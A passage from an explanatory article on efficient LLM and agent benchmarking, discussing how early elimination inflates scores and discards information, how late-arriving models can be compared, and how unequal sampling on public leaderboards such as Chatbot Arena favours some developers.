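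A tester can correct for this by testing the chosen model on new questions and reporting only that result, because luck in the selection can't raise a score on questions that weren't used to select the model. In the example, 100 new questions add 1.6% to the 6,400 evaluations, but the score on them still has a standard error of 4 points, so a larger new test is worth running. If an agent benchmark has no spare tasks, the tester can run the same tasks again. This removes the luck of the first runs but not any advantage the winner has on those particular tasks.

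The inflated 89% score doesn't make the choice of model worse, because all 64 models are equally good. It becomes a problem when a company publishes it or compares it with the fresh score of a model that arrives later.

### What early elimination throws away

In the halving example, the tester drops 32 of the 64 models after 15 questions each. That is enough to rank them roughly but not to show how each one does in different subjects. If the questions cover ten subjects, the tester has one or two results per subject for each dropped model.

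A full set of results can show why a system did badly. The reference translations in *In the Blind* combined the output of several models, and human raters gave them an average of 75.8 out of 100. They scored 86.8 on software text and 63.2 on speech. On segments where the team had kept a translation by GPT-5.5 or a Gemini model, the references scored within 2.1 points of the six strongest systems. Where it had kept one from an open translation model, they were 14 to 17 points behind. The team could trace the problem to its selection step because people had scored 7,666 of the segments.

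Early results can also reflect faults in the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes an instruction not to guess, which led Claude Opus 4.1 to withhold some answers it had found. Hugging Face reports that errors in the test environment affected about 40% of runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench. A tester who dropped a model after a few such tasks might never learn that the benchmark had caused the poor results.

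Rare serious failures are even easier to miss. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help read agents' logs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card. If an agent makes such a mistake in one task out of 200, the chance of seeing it at least once is 7% in a 15-task test, 39% in a 100-task test and 99% in a 983-task test. Ndzomga's filter could make this worse, because it removes the tasks that most agents solve, where an unusual failure would stand out.

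Early elimination tests the winner most, which makes sense if only the winner will be used and it passes its safety checks. If it fails them, the tester needs a replacement and may know little about the other candidates. Giving all of the last few finalists a longer test costs little compared with a full evaluation. WMT tests weak systems less without dropping them, which also preserves some information about every system.

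If every leaderboard eliminated models early, other researchers would also have less data for designing short tests. Ndzomga's study was possible only because HAL and Terminal-Bench publish results for each agent on each task, and tinyBenchmarks and PULSE also use complete results from earlier models. This gives public benchmarks a reason to pay for full runs that a company choosing a model for itself doesn't have.

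### Models that arrive late

Successive halving and successive rejects assume that all the candidate models are available at the start. In practice, new models come out soon after the test ends. The tester can run a new model on the items that the winner answered and make a paired comparison, paying only for the new model's run. This works if the tester kept the winner's result on each item and the provider has not changed the winning model since.

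Methods that don't eliminate models can add new ones during the evaluation. UCB-E gives a large bonus to models with few results, so it tests new models more often at first. The confusion minimization method in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* does the same, because results from new models reduce the uncertainty most.

A shortened benchmark becomes less reliable as models improve. Ndzomga found this on Terminal-Bench, which grew from 50 agents to 101 in three and a half months. A sudden jump in ability reduced reliability more than gradual progress did. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark now and then, and choosing new tasks if the rank correlation falls below 0.75. That threshold is loose for anyone choosing a model, since at 0.75 roughly one pair of models in five is in the wrong order.

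### Unequal sampling on public leaderboards

Adaptive methods save votes by showing some models more often than others. On a public leaderboard, developers of the models shown more often also collect more of the users' questions and votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers of proprietary models received 61.4% of all the data from Chatbot Arena. The paper estimates that training on this data can improve a model's rank significantly, so a model's high position could partly result from the data its developer collected earlier.

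Unequal sampling is still statistically defensible. In simulations by Sargent and colleagues, it certified the best model more often than equal sampling did, and their weighting also removes the distortion from uneven votes. But weighting can't correct for changes a developer makes to a model after learning from the extra data.

Chatbot Arena's operators committed to a consistent sampling rate in a December 2024 policy, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports anecdotal signs that differences continued afterwards. Equal rates would remove one source of unequal data but require more votes than adaptive sampling. An operator could keep adaptive sampling and reduce the advantage some developers get from extra data by publishing the sampling rates and giving every developer the same data. A company comparing models privately doesn't face this problem, since the developers never see its test.
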